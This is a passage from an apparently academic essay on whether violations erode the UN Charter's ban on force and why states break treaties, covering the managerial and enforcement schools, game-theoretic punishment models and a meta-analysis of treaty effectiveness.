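Louis Henkin, of Columbia University, replied in 1971 that it was too early to declare Article 2(4) dead. Its purpose was to set a standard of behaviour and help deter violations, and he thought it had done both. Franck had judged the rule by its failures, but its successes were wars that governments decided not to start. The problem of comparison from the previous section is especially severe here because a government that decides against an invasion rarely explains why. Neither Henkin nor Franck could show how many wars, if any, the ban had prevented.

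Michael Glennon, of Tufts University, revived the sceptical view before the Iraq war. In a November 2002 newspaper article, he argued that states had violated the ban on using force so often that it no longer bound them, and that attacking Iraq "would not be unlawful", even without the Security Council's approval. Kohen, in *Is the U.S. Practice of Using Force Changing International Law?*, called this a radical assertion without a solid foundation in legal reasoning. Glennon later offered a general theory, which Anderson (2005) summarises in *Michael Glennon's "How International Rules Die"*. Glennon argues that when states violate a rule excessively, it is replaced by one that lets them do as they like.

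The theory depends on consent. Glennon (2003), in *Sometimes a Great Notion*, reasons that if states are bound only by rules they accept, they must be able to withdraw their acceptance. In his view, a state that can release itself from an obligation was never really bound by it. Most international lawyers would answer that a state can consent to a rule without keeping a right to leave at will, just as someone who signs a contract can't cancel it by breaking it. Glennon replies that nothing in a system built on consent could make such a commitment permanent.

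Henkin wrote that almost all nations observe almost all of international law almost all of the time. Glennon accepts this but makes a point that is harder to dismiss, that the exceptions tend to involve the most powerful states and the most important rules. States' compliance with the rules on aviation and mail is no evidence that they comply with the rules on war. But even if the ban on force works poorly, that does not by itself establish that it has lapsed.

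Slaughter (2003), in *Misreading the Record*, disputed the standard by which Glennon judged the Charter. Glennon had called the attempt to subject force to law the founders' grand dream and said it had failed. Slaughter quoted *Time* magazine, which during the founding conference in 1945 called the Charter "written for a world of power, tempered by a little reason". The founders gave five states a veto and can hardly have expected the law to restrain those five as firmly as other states.

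Glennon also recognised that writing about a rule's collapse can help cause it, since governments may be more willing to break a rule if scholars say it has lapsed. Pretending the rule is still effective may work for a while, but he thinks it eventually discredits the law and delays reform.

### Nicaragua and the meaning of an excuse

In 1986 the ICJ considered how breaches affect a rule. The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours, attacked ports and oil installations, and armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It said it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of arming. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction on a condition that prevented the judges from ruling on breaches of the UN Charter. They therefore had to apply customary law, which meant deciding whether the ban on force was still part of it when states broke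 the ban so often.

The International Court of Justice held that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience. It is enough that states generally act consistently with the rule and that inconsistent conduct is generally treated as a breach of it, not as a sign of a new rule. When a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within it, the court said, the significance of this is "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule", whether or not the exception really applies.

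The court added that a state could help to change the law by claiming a new right or an unprecedented exception, if other states shared the claim in principle. The United States had not made such a claim. American officials had cited Nicaragua's ideology, armaments and foreign policy, but the judges treated these reasons as statements of policy. As a legal justification, the United States relied only on the established right of collective self-defence, under which one state may help another that has suffered an armed attack.

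That defence failed on the facts and the law. Supplying arms to another country's rebels did not amount to an armed attack, and El Salvador did not publicly say it had suffered one until August 1984, almost three years after the American operations began. The ban was still law, and the United States had broken it.

### Excuses that nobody believes

Glennon calls the court's reasoning circular. A government may object to a rule entirely and still plead an exception to avoid retribution. Glennon thinks it more sensible to infer from a violation that the state disagrees with the rule.

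Glennon may well be right about motives, but the International Court of Justice's argument doesn't depend on sincerity. A state that pleads self-defence publicly accepts self-defence as the standard by which others may judge it. If it invents an excuse because it fears retribution, other states are still punishing violations, which is poor evidence that the rule has disappeared. The court did consider sincerity for a different purpose. The Charter requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The United States never did, and the judges treated this as a sign that it may not have believed its own defence.

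*Article 2(4) and Authoritarian International Law* (Ginsburg, 2022) describes the elaborate excuses Russia prepared for attacking Ukraine. Russia issued passports to people in eastern Ukraine so it could claim to be protecting its own nationals. In February 2022 it recognised two breakaway regions as independent states, which gave it a nominal right to defend them, and invaded three days later. It also claimed to be preventing genocide. Russia was mostly using false or manufactured facts to support familiar legal arguments, so accepting that it lied does not change what the ban on the use of force prohibits.

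An excuse that stretches the law is more dangerous to the rule. O'Connell (2024) writes in *What Remains of Law Against War* that the United States has attacked Iraq in almost every year since 1991, with various inadequate justifications. For the full invasion of 2003, it relied on Security Council resolutions adopted thirteen years earlier to defend Kuwait. If other states accept arguments like this, the exceptions grow and the same conduct stops being a breach. The ban would still be in the Charter, but for more and more attacks the answer to the second of the six questions, whether the rule forbade the conduct, would be "no".

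### No excuse at all

The court's reasoning seems to apply less well to a state that offers no legal excuse. On 3 January 2026, American forces struck Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug and terrorism charges. Alexianu (2026), in *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use of Force?*, notes that the United States did not try to justify this under the Charter in its official statement to the Security Council. It filed no report of self-defence and called the raid a "law enforcement operation". The label has no legal effect, as a post on the German Völkerrechtsblog explains, because the law on force applies whenever one state uses force on another's territory.

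Alexianu argues that the silence protected the rule, because custom could not change when the United States had proposed no new exception for other states to endorse. A compilation of reactions lists 119 states as critical, 46 states and organisations as mixed or neutral, and 25 states as supportive. None of the supporters defended the raid's legality. The Greek prime minister welcomed the end of Maduro's regime but said it was not the time to comment on the legality of the recent actions.

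But Alexianu also calls the silence a "double-edged sword", since it leaves the law in books unchanged but puts at risk the law's place in governments' decisions. Diekjobst (2026), in *Comparing Iraq and Venezuela*, is more worried about this. The United States and its allies gave legal arguments, however weak, for invading Iraq, and Diekjobst concludes that international law has since lost its "discursive power", or its influence on how governments argue. Critics can at least refute a false excuse. On the court's reasoning, a state that openly refuses to give an excuse does not confirm the rule, and if many states refused, there would eventually be little evidence that they still thought the ban binding.

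### When breaches do change the law

Breaches can change or end a rule if other states accept the conduct as lawful and a new customary rule or exception forms. The ICJ requires the practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", and the International Law Commission looks for broad and representative acceptance of it as law, with little or no objection. Some scholars think such a rule now lets a state attack an armed group abroad if the host government is "unwilling or unable" to stop it, but others disagree. Peremptory norms, the few fundamental rules from which states may not depart even by agreement, are harder still to change. They include the ban on aggression, the gravest form of unlawful force.

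Rules can also lapse through disuse, which lawyers call desuetude. Anderson's example is a provision of the Third Geneva Convention on paying prisoners of war a few Swiss francs a day. Its neglect seems to worry no one. Alexianu notes that it is unclear whether a customary rule lapses when states stop following it, when they stop believing it binding, or only when both have happened. Occasional violations do not end a rule, which continues if enough states follow it and identify departures as breaches. A treaty rule can also lapse if the parties' conduct shows that they have all agreed to abandon it. That is difficult to argue for Article 2(4), because governments keep citing it against one another.

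The remaining way a broken rule can stop being law is through termination of the treaty for *material breach*, under Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without a legal basis or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two parties, the victim may then terminate or suspend it. In a treaty with more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement. A specially affected party may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. Provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties are exempt, so if one army murders prisoners, the other is still bound by its duties.

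A material breach lets the other parties terminate or suspend a treaty, which stays in force until they do. In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part of the work and declared the treaty terminated in May 1992. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that both sides had acted unlawfully and that the treaty was still in force. Not every grievance justifies suspending a treaty. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan in April 2025, citing mainly cross-border terrorism, and Dawn argues that the treaty remains binding.

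Suppose the downstream state on the Velm tires of waiting for the commission to act and lawfully suspends the treaty between itself and the polluter. Before the suspension, the polluter was breaching the treaty by discharging nine tonnes of mercury a year. Afterwards, unless custom or another treaty forbids those discharges, the polluter no longer owes the downstream state any limit, and an enforcement failure has become a legal one. The suspension would not help the fishery. Threatening to suspend a treaty works better where each side restrains itself in return for the other's restraint.

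Breaches can change the law, but a state answers for its conduct under the rules in force at the time, so an exception that states accept in 2030 would not make an attack in 2026 lawful. States also cannot avoid the ban on force by treating the Charter as broken. The ICJ explained in its Nicaragua judgment that where a rule exists in both treaty and custom, one state's breach does not excuse another from following the customary rule.

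### Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran

Scholars have interpreted the wars since 2022 in both Franck's and Henkin's ways, sometimes using the same evidence. On 2 March 2022, the United Nations General Assembly voted by 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression, with 35 abstentions and 12 states absent. Ginsburg thinks the reaction reinforced Article 2(4), because the majority included many non-democracies and even Russia's authoritarian neighbours were lukewarm about the invasion. Kazakhstan sent no soldiers and abstained from the vote, although Russian-led troops had helped to save its government months earlier.

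O'Connell emphasises that China, India and fifty other states withheld their support, and says the law against war "appears to be dead", at least for those who think law depends entirely on what states do and accept. O'Connell traces the decline partly to a "rules-based order" that the United States and its allies promoted after the Cold War, which in this account let them use force with only thin legal support. Many governments saw a double standard, and objected more strongly when the United States voted against ceasefire resolutions on Gaza. Terry, in *The Abandonment of the Ban on the Use of Force*, similarly dates the erosion to Western interventions in the late 1990s.

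O'Connell nevertheless thinks that the ban survives, because it belongs to natural law, which holds regardless of what states do. But if no amount of violation could end the ban, we can't judge from its survival whether it restrains anyone. O'Connell's practical remedy is for influential states to set an example by obeying the law themselves, and this remedy doesn't depend on the natural law argument.

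The attacks of 2026 have strengthened the pessimists' case. The United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February, and DW reports that their grounds included restricting its ballistic missile programme and ending its support for terrorist groups. Critics replied that neither fell within the Charter's exceptions. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* treats the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, the Caracas raid and the new war as one escalating pattern that shows Washington regards the ban as optional. Muharemovic (2026), in *Lex Humana*, sees some resilience in the swift legal condemnation of the war, but concludes that the ban imposes only rhetorical and diplomatic penalties and has never stopped a great power from acting when its vital interests were at stake.

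These writers disagree much more about the ban's influence than about its existence. They mostly describe the attacks as unlawful, and do not repeat Glennon's 2002 claim that the rule has lapsed and the attacker is free to act. On that reading, Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran are enforcement failures, in which the Security Council had the power to respond but the attacker was a permanent member with a veto. Alexianu warns that this could change quickly if governments accept later violations as lawful or, worse, copy them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Whither International Law After Iran and Venezuela?* (2026) adds that legal argument alone will not be enough, and that governments must also confront the double standards in the order they are defending. Few supporters of the Caracas raid have been willing to say whether they thought it legal.

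## Why do states break rules they have accepted?

The governments that attacked Ukraine, Venezuela and Iran knowingly broke the rule. In *On Compliance* (1993), the American lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argue that states rarely set out to violate treaties they have accepted, and that apparent disobedience usually has a more mundane explanation. Their view became known as the managerial school because it treats a breach as a problem for the treaty's members to solve together rather than an offence to punish. The rival enforcement school holds that states break rules when they benefit from doing so, so a treaty that demands real sacrifices needs credible penalties.

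The dispute bears on the last of the six questions, whether a violator lacked the capacity to comply or gained more than it lost. It also raises a doubt about the whole test. States write treaties knowing roughly how well anyone will enforce them, so weak enforcement may cause weak rules.

### Ambiguity, incapacity and time

Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply but do not claim to have proved it. Lawyers often repeat Henkin's remark about how widely states obey international law, yet Chayes and Chayes know of nobody who has backed it with data. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider the opposite claim, that states keep promises only when it suits them, equally untestable.

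They prefer their own assumption because it is more useful to people trying to make treaties work, and because it is plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate the value of every obligation, so ministries follow the rule by default. Governments have also usually spent years shaping a treaty's text to fit their interests, and would hardly take such care if they did not expect it to bind them.

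Ambiguous language is one cause of breaches that are not deliberate. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the WTO, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised a "voluntary restraint agreement", under which private Japanese producers promised to sell less. The United States had imposed no quota, though the producers might well have expected one if they had refused. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether the agreement violated GATT. More detailed rules solve only part of the problem, because precise rules create loopholes, as they do in tax codes.

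Another cause is a lack of capacity. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide is much harder because the government has to pass laws, write regulations and check that power stations and drivers follow them. Some governments lack the scientists, officials or money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts found that the great majority of the others were developing countries, most of which could not report without technical help.

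The remaining cause is time, because economies take years to adjust and circumstances change after states sign a treaty. A state judged too early can look disobedient when it is making progress. The Soviet Union probably had the means to destroy the nuclear weapons it had agreed to give up, but it broke apart, and many of its successor states may not have had the technicians or the money.

Chayes and Chayes treat these causes as legal defences. If the other members accept the defence and the state has acted in good faith, there was strictly speaking no violation. Their remedies follow from the causes. Better dispute settlement procedures deal with ambiguity, money and technical help deal with incapacity, and openness about what each state is doing helps bring policies into line over time. Members also keep asking a suspected violator to explain itself until it runs out of excuses and must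 either conform or openly defy the rule, which even powerful states find uncomfortable.

They don't expect perfect obedience. Many American communities seem content for drivers on interstate highways to average about ten miles an hour over the limit, and a treaty's members can likewise tolerate some breaches if its basic bargain survives. They also don't rule out coercion in egregious cases, and report that Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions.

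*Reflections on International Environmental Adjudication* (Cardesa-Salzmann, 2021) describes a general trend in environmental agreements towards managerial compliance mechanisms, including the gently worded non-compliance procedures mentioned earlier.

### The three causes and the six questions

Each of the three causes raises a different difficulty for the test.

| Cause of the apparent breach | Where it enters the test | Diagnosis | Remedy |
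|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous text | Question 2: did the rule forbid the conduct? | Unsettled; a legal failure if the permissive reading is right | Clarify the text |
| Lack of capacity | Question 6: could the violator comply? | Neither legal nor enforcement failure | Money, training, equipment |
| Slow transition | Question 2 if the treaty allows time, otherwise question 6 | No breach yet, or temporary incapacity | Patience, a realistic timetable |
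| Lasting change in circumstances | Question 6 at first, then question 2 | A rule that no longer fits may become a legal failure | Amend or reinterpret the treaty |

If applied mechanically, the test can mistake incapacity for an enforcement failure. Suppose a poor country misses its target for cutting ozone-destroying chemicals, and the other members could suspend its trading privileges but send engineers instead. The fifth question is whether those with enforcement powers used them. The members did not, so the first "no" comes there and suggests an enforcement failure. But they had a good reason not to punish a state that could not comply. The sixth question is therefore worth answering even after an earlier "no", because unused penalties are not a failure if incapacity caused the breach.

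Capacity can also change what the treaty requires. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a state may be "in compliance" with an emissions treaty once it has taken the formal legislative and administrative steps, even if those steps do not have the intended effect on power stations. If the treaty obliges a state only to legislate, continuing pollution does not breach it, and the result is a legal failure rather than an enforcement failure.

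### Shallow treaties and the school orchestra

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that states mostly comply with their treaties and that formal punishment is rare. They use a story about a school board to argue that this does not show enforcement is unimportant.

A school board member suspects that music teachers exaggerate the harm done by budget cuts. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and at fifteen in a rival district that has kept up its support for music. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But she has not controlled for the difficulty of the music. An orchestra that rarely rehearses can avoid embarrassment by playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky.

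Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect members to keep breaking, so existing treaties are disproportionately ones that states will obey without much pressure. Because of this selection problem, a high rate of compliance with existing treaties is weak evidence of how states would treat more demanding ones.

The equivalent of musical difficulty is *depth*. In theory, Downs and colleagues define it as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that a treaty captures. Nobody can observe that share, so in practice they use how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers can estimate what states would have done from the situation when they signed, or by projecting the earlier trend. Both estimates are crude. If pollution was about to fall anyway, measuring from the date of signature makes the treaty look deeper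 than it was.

Some of the best-known agreements look shallow on this measure. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none. SALT II made each side cut its launchers and bombers, but by one estimate it still allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. A country has little reason to cheat on a treaty that lets it do most of what it had planned.

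The selection problem also affects comparisons between treaty members and non-members. *Screening or constraining?* (2023) explains that both schools expect members to meet a treaty's targets more often than outsiders, but for different reasons. The managerial school thinks the treaty constrains those who join, while the enforcement school thinks it mostly screens them, because states join when the target is easy for them. If screening is the explanation, the members' advantage should shrink or vanish after controlling for how ambitious each state's target was.

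The rarity of punishment is also poor evidence of whether enforcement matters, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Few sanctions could mean that enforcement is irrelevant or that it is highly effective. Downs (1998) makes the same point in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* about disputes that states settle informally. Like plea bargains, these settlements may depend on what both sides expect from a formal hearing.

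The managerial school's explanations also fit violations of some treaties badly. European subsidies for oilseeds, American limits on sugar imports and Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus all violated GATT. Few of those responsible for the more flagrant violations said they were confused about the rules, and rich countries could hardly claim that they lacked the capacity to comply. Downs and colleagues attribute most of these breaches to domestic industries that rewarded politicians for protecting them.

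The two schools explain the same success differently. In Mitchell's comparison, compliance was close to perfect when tankers had to install equipment that kept oil out of their ballast water. Chayes and Chayes stress that this rule was easy to monitor. Downs and colleagues reply that it also carried a much stronger penalty, because ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. The new rule improved both detection and punishment, so this case does not show which mattered more.

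### Why deeper treaties need longer punishments

The enforcement school's central claim is that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Downs and colleagues derive this claim from a model of two countries that trade with each other.

In a game theory model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they did not cooperate, and a treaty commits both to the same percentage cut. Both gain if both comply, but each would gain more by raising its own tariff again while the other kept its tariff low. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the countries interact only once, both cheat. If they trade year after year, each can threaten to respond to cheating by abandoning the treaty for a fixed number of periods, with both returning to high tariffs.

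Let B be what a country gains in each period from the treaty, compared with a tariff war. Let C be the extra profit from cheating for one period, before the other country reacts. If the punishment lasts n periods, cheating does not pay as long as

C ≤ B × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The discount factor of 0.95 reflects an interest rate of about 5 per cent, so a loss next year matters slightly less than a loss today. The cheat loses about 1.85 times B over two periods of punishment. Because each later period counts for less, the cheat loses only 19 times B even if the punishment never ends.

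As tariff cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the simple version of the model that Downs and colleagues set out in an appendix, the extra profit from cheating rises with the square of the tariff cut. Doubling the cut quadruples that profit but raises the treaty's benefit by a smaller factor. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and a 37.19 per cent cut needs permanent punishment. Beyond that, cheating is profitable even if the punishment is permanent.

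The exact ceiling depends on the assumed payoffs and discount factor, so it is not a forecast of real tariffs. A more patient government would have more to lose from a long tariff war and could sustain a deeper treaty. Countries can also strengthen a threat by linking the treaty to, for example, a loan or another agreement. The more robust general result is that a deeper treaty usually needs a stronger threat where states have a reason to cheat.

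This creates a problem for the law of countermeasures. In the model, a punishment must hurt the cheat at least as much as cheating helped it, whatever the victim lost, and Downs and colleagues say that fairness has to take second place. But Iwasawa's rule is that countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury. If a state saves a billion dollars by polluting a river and the fishery downstream is worth ten million, even the largest lawful countermeasure may be far too small to deter it.

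The model does not cover treaties in which nobody gains by cheating. For example, states that agree on a common procedure for emergencies at sea all want to use the same one, so they need no punishments. Downs accepts that most agreements need little enforcement, and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to deal with breaches of them. The main disagreement is about treaties that would require large sacrifices, and many of those treaties do not exist yet.

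### Fifty environmental treaties

Downs and two colleagues looked for the predicted link in fifty multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Another five were too vague to classify, for example allowing members to take "appropriate action". Only ten named a specific sanction or sanctioning procedure, fines, or domestic enforcement.

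The researchers scored each treaty for enforcement and for depth. The correlation between the scores was 0.74 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Deeper treaties tended to have stronger enforcement provisions, as the enforcement school predicted. A managerialist who thinks such provisions are nearly irrelevant has to explain why states bother to negotiate them for their most demanding agreements.

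The correlation cannot show that enforcement made the treaties work. Governments may attach penalties to deep treaties because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that penalties help. Downs acknowledges this and says the cleanest test would compare deep treaties that differ only in whether states can enforce them. Such pairs are hard to find if, as the theory predicts, states seldom write deep treaties without enforcement.

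The measure of depth is also a problem. The researchers scored how much behaviour had changed since states signed each treaty, according to published accounts, rather than how much change the treaty demanded. A treaty with modest demands would look deep if a new technology made the pollution disappear, and a demanding treaty that everyone ignored would look shallow. If penalties improve compliance, treaties that have them will show more change even if they demand no more than other treaties. So the correlation mixes up how much states promised with how much they did. The sample also leaves out every treaty that states failed to conclude because they could not agree on enforcement.

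The next section covers other research that has tried to isolate the effect of enforcement provisions on harm. A close look at a single treaty that some states failed to obey is more useful for the dispute about motives.

### The Gothenburg Protocol

In the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, mostly European states accepted limits on several air pollutants, to be met by 2010. It is a good test of the managerial school because each state had a numerical target and about a decade to reach it. Norway had been a leader in cutting cross-border air pollution, but it fell far short of its target for nitrogen oxides. Tveit (2018), in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*, finds little evidence that any of the managerial school's explanations accounts for this.

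Tests covering more of the protocol's parties, also published in 2018, gave similar results. The text was clear and the parties had not disagreed about its meaning, so ambiguity does not explain the violations. Statistical analysis found no positive effect of political capacity on compliance. The parties had enough time to comply, and unexpected developments explained only a small part of the shortfall.

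Tveit also finds Norway's policies inconsistent with the enforcement school's account, because in 2007 the government imposed a tax on nitrogen oxide emissions, although too late to meet the deadline. A government that had simply calculated that breaking the rule was to its advantage would presumably not have imposed the tax. Norway could comply and did not obviously gain by failing to, so the case seems closer to procrastination than to incapacity or cheating. The explanation may lie in how the government handled its deadline.

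One protocol cannot settle why states break rules they have accepted. Most of its parties are fairly wealthy, and capacity probably matters more in the developing countries that struggled to report under the Montreal Protocol. Some earlier studies find that capacity helps states comply, while several find no effect. A newer comparison of environmental cases also suggests that no single explanation is enough. The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks* reports that several ways of getting states to implement their obligations can succeed, but each only under specific conditions. Its cases range from hazardous waste to marine protection, and from powerful courts to cooperative committees.

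Downs argues that ambiguity and incapacity can be deliberate, which is a reason to be careful with such tests. Negotiators sometimes leave a clause vague on purpose so that they can announce an agreement they have not reached, and governments can later use the vagueness as an excuse. Asking the parties to clarify such a clause will probably fail, because they left it vague when they could not agree. Capacity is also partly a choice, since politicians often find money and staff for oversight after a scandal. And if the usual response to a breach is extra funding, other states may conclude that there is no hurry to comply. An evaluator who finds that a state had too few inspectors should therefore ask whether it could have hired more.

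### How weak enforcement leads to weak rules

The two schools agree on more than their dispute suggests. Chayes and Chayes write that states may refuse strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, which may lead to a looser agreement. They also think that if members constantly break a treaty, the original bargain probably did not reflect their interests. Their disagreement with Downs and colleagues is about what to do next.

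When the prospects for enforcement are poor, negotiators can write a strict rule without the means to enforce it, as the states on the Tarrow did, or a lax rule that hardly needs enforcing. An outsider would see missing enforcement powers in the first treaty and a legal failure in the second, although both have the same cause.

Suppose that when the states on the Osk negotiated their treaty, the downstream government asked for a limit of one tonne of mercury. The upstream government refused to admit inspectors or accept penalties. Without either, the others did not believe it would keep to one tonne, and nobody wanted a treaty that failed in its first year, so they settled on ten tonnes. Applying the six questions correctly identifies the limit as the immediate fault. But if the states only lower it to one tonne, they will face the problem that made them choose ten. They need to negotiate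 the limit and the inspections together.

Not every lax rule results from an enforcement failure. The Osk's mercury limit might be high because scientists underestimated the danger, or because the upstream government would have refused a lower one however well anyone enforced it. The negotiating record can help distinguish these explanations. If the parties abandoned a stricter draft after arguing about inspections, that would point to enforcement.

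Governments may also want weak enforcement, as Downs suggests they did under GATT. Politicians usually benefited from free trade, but they knew that in a severe recession industries competing with imports would demand protection, and that refusing might cost them an election. They couldn't predict when this would happen, and a clause allowing violations on demand would have invited abuse. So they accepted penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to let them break the rules when they needed to. When states later wanted deeper commitments, they also strengthened enforcement. Under GATT, the losing party could block a ruling, whereas under the WTO a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Downs thinks there would have been no agreement without such changes.

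Chayes and Chayes think weak treaties can be a good start because modest duties can bring reluctant states into a process whose rules tighten as they learn more. In 1985, for example, states signed a convention on the ozone layer with no substantive limits. Two years later they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out by the same date.

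Downs compared two groups of environmental agreements. Fourteen generally had broad membership, soft initial duties and little enforcement, while seven began with fewer members and stronger enforcement. The median treaty in the stricter group achieved significantly more, even after he allowed for the number of members, and nearly a third of the softer treaties appeared to have achieved nothing. The stricter treaties also expanded their membership by an average of 308 per cent, which suggests that enforcement does not necessarily frighten states away. With so few treaties and a rough measure of depth, this evidence is suggestive at best. The states that founded the stricter treaties may simply have been keener than the rest.

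Enforcement also costs money, and this affects which treaties states conclude. In a game-theoretic model by McEvoy and Stranlund, costly enforcement makes environmental cooperation worthwhile in fewer situations, but the treaties that do form attract more members. States that cannot afford to police a strict treaty may therefore have no treaty. The answer to the first of the six questions is then "no", and the failure again looks purely legal.

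A good compliance record should therefore prompt us to ask how much the treaty demanded. Chayes and Chayes write in a footnote that every member of the whaling convention kept within its quota, yet whale numbers collapsed because the convention's commission had allowed too large a catch. It later emerged that Soviet fleets had concealed large illegal catches, so compliance was worse than they thought. But the quotas were so high that honest reporting alone would not have prevented the collapse.

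## Do treaties with enforcement provisions work better?

Downs found that environmental treaties with stronger penalties also changed behaviour more, but could not show that the penalties caused the difference. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues made the widest attempt to find out in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), which combined other researchers' estimates of treaties' effects in six fields: trade and finance, the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security. They concluded that only trade and finance treaties consistently have their intended effects, and that in the other fields enforcement is the only design choice that seems to help. They had much less evidence for the conclusion about enforcement than for the one about trade.

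### From 24,096 records to 82 studies

The project began as a public health review. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), published in advance, describes the plan to find every quantitative study of how an international law had affected health or its "social determinants", which include armed conflict, poverty, pollution and trade. Two reviewers would screen each title and abstract separately, and pairs of reviewers would then read the full texts.

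The search produced 24,096 records, and 224 studies qualified. The final review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out bilateral arms agreements such as SALT. Only about 82 of the studies reported their results in enough detail to combine, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier. Those studies supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties. About 3,000 multilateral treaties are in force, according to Simmons (2010) in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, so the sample is small. It probably also favours treaties whose effects are easy to measure.

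One study might measure trade between two countries and another use a score for torture. To put such results on one scale, the team converted each to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). They then averaged the results within each field and checked whether the 95 per cent confidence interval around the average included zero.

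A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. Suppose one treaty raised trade by 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.5, and another cut torture by 20 per cent with a standard error of 15. The Z-statistic would be 4 for the trade treaty and about 1.3 for the torture treaty, although most people would think the torture treaty had achieved more. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, whereas governments hide torture, so part of the gap between trade and the other fields may reflect data quality.

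The team also recorded whether each treaty had any of four accountability mechanisms. Transparency mechanisms require members to share information, oversight mechanisms monitor members, and complaint mechanisms provide a forum for grievances. Enforcement mechanisms provide for a specific sanction or consequence, delivered by a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples.

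This coding records what enforcement a treaty provides for, so the Velm treaty would count as having enforcement even though its commission voted to do nothing. Of the six questions, the study bears on whether someone had the authority to respond, but not on whether they used it.

### The results by field

Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. *More harm than good*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, lists GATT and the founding treaties of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Association of South East Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the best performers. Poirier and Hoffman note that the studies also linked GATT to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, outcomes that had little to do with tariffs.

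In the other five fields, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. This finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because an average close to zero can come from treaties that do nothing or from too few good studies. Poirier and Hoffman write that many of these treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". Only five of the 53 treaties were environmental.

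Some estimates suggested that treaties did harm. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst record, with lower human rights ratings from Amnesty International, no improvement in health and more child labour. One study of the Convention against Torture found that governments were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found that signing made torture more likely.

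Treaties negotiated in small forums seemed to achieve more than those with a hundred or more members. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it, which would make the poor results of large treaties partly a legal failure. But small groups may consist of like-minded states that would have cooperated anyway.

### How strong is the evidence on enforcement?

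Among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only ones that made a detectable difference, compared with transparency, oversight and complaint mechanisms, according to figures reported by Down To Earth.

| Field | Treaties in the sample | With an enforcement mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

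The finding compares two environmental treaties with 31 others, nearly all on different subjects. If one of the two dealt with a pollutant that industry could cheaply replace, it would be hard to separate statistically the effect of its sanctions from the effect of the problem being easy to solve.

The coding is also debatable. The European Convention on Human Rights appears to be among the 28 treaties coded as lacking enforcement, yet its court can order governments to compensate victims. Because only two treaties are coded as having enforcement, reclassifying a single treaty could change the result.

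In trade and finance, treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism. This does not necessarily support the managerial school, because trade agreements are what Simmons calls self-enforcing. A country that raises its tariffs can expect its partners to raise theirs, as in the model that Downs and colleagues used. Human rights treaties do not have this deterrent, since no government would respond to torture abroad by torturing its own citizens. The lack of a sanctions clause is therefore a much more serious defect in a human rights treaty than in a tariff agreement.

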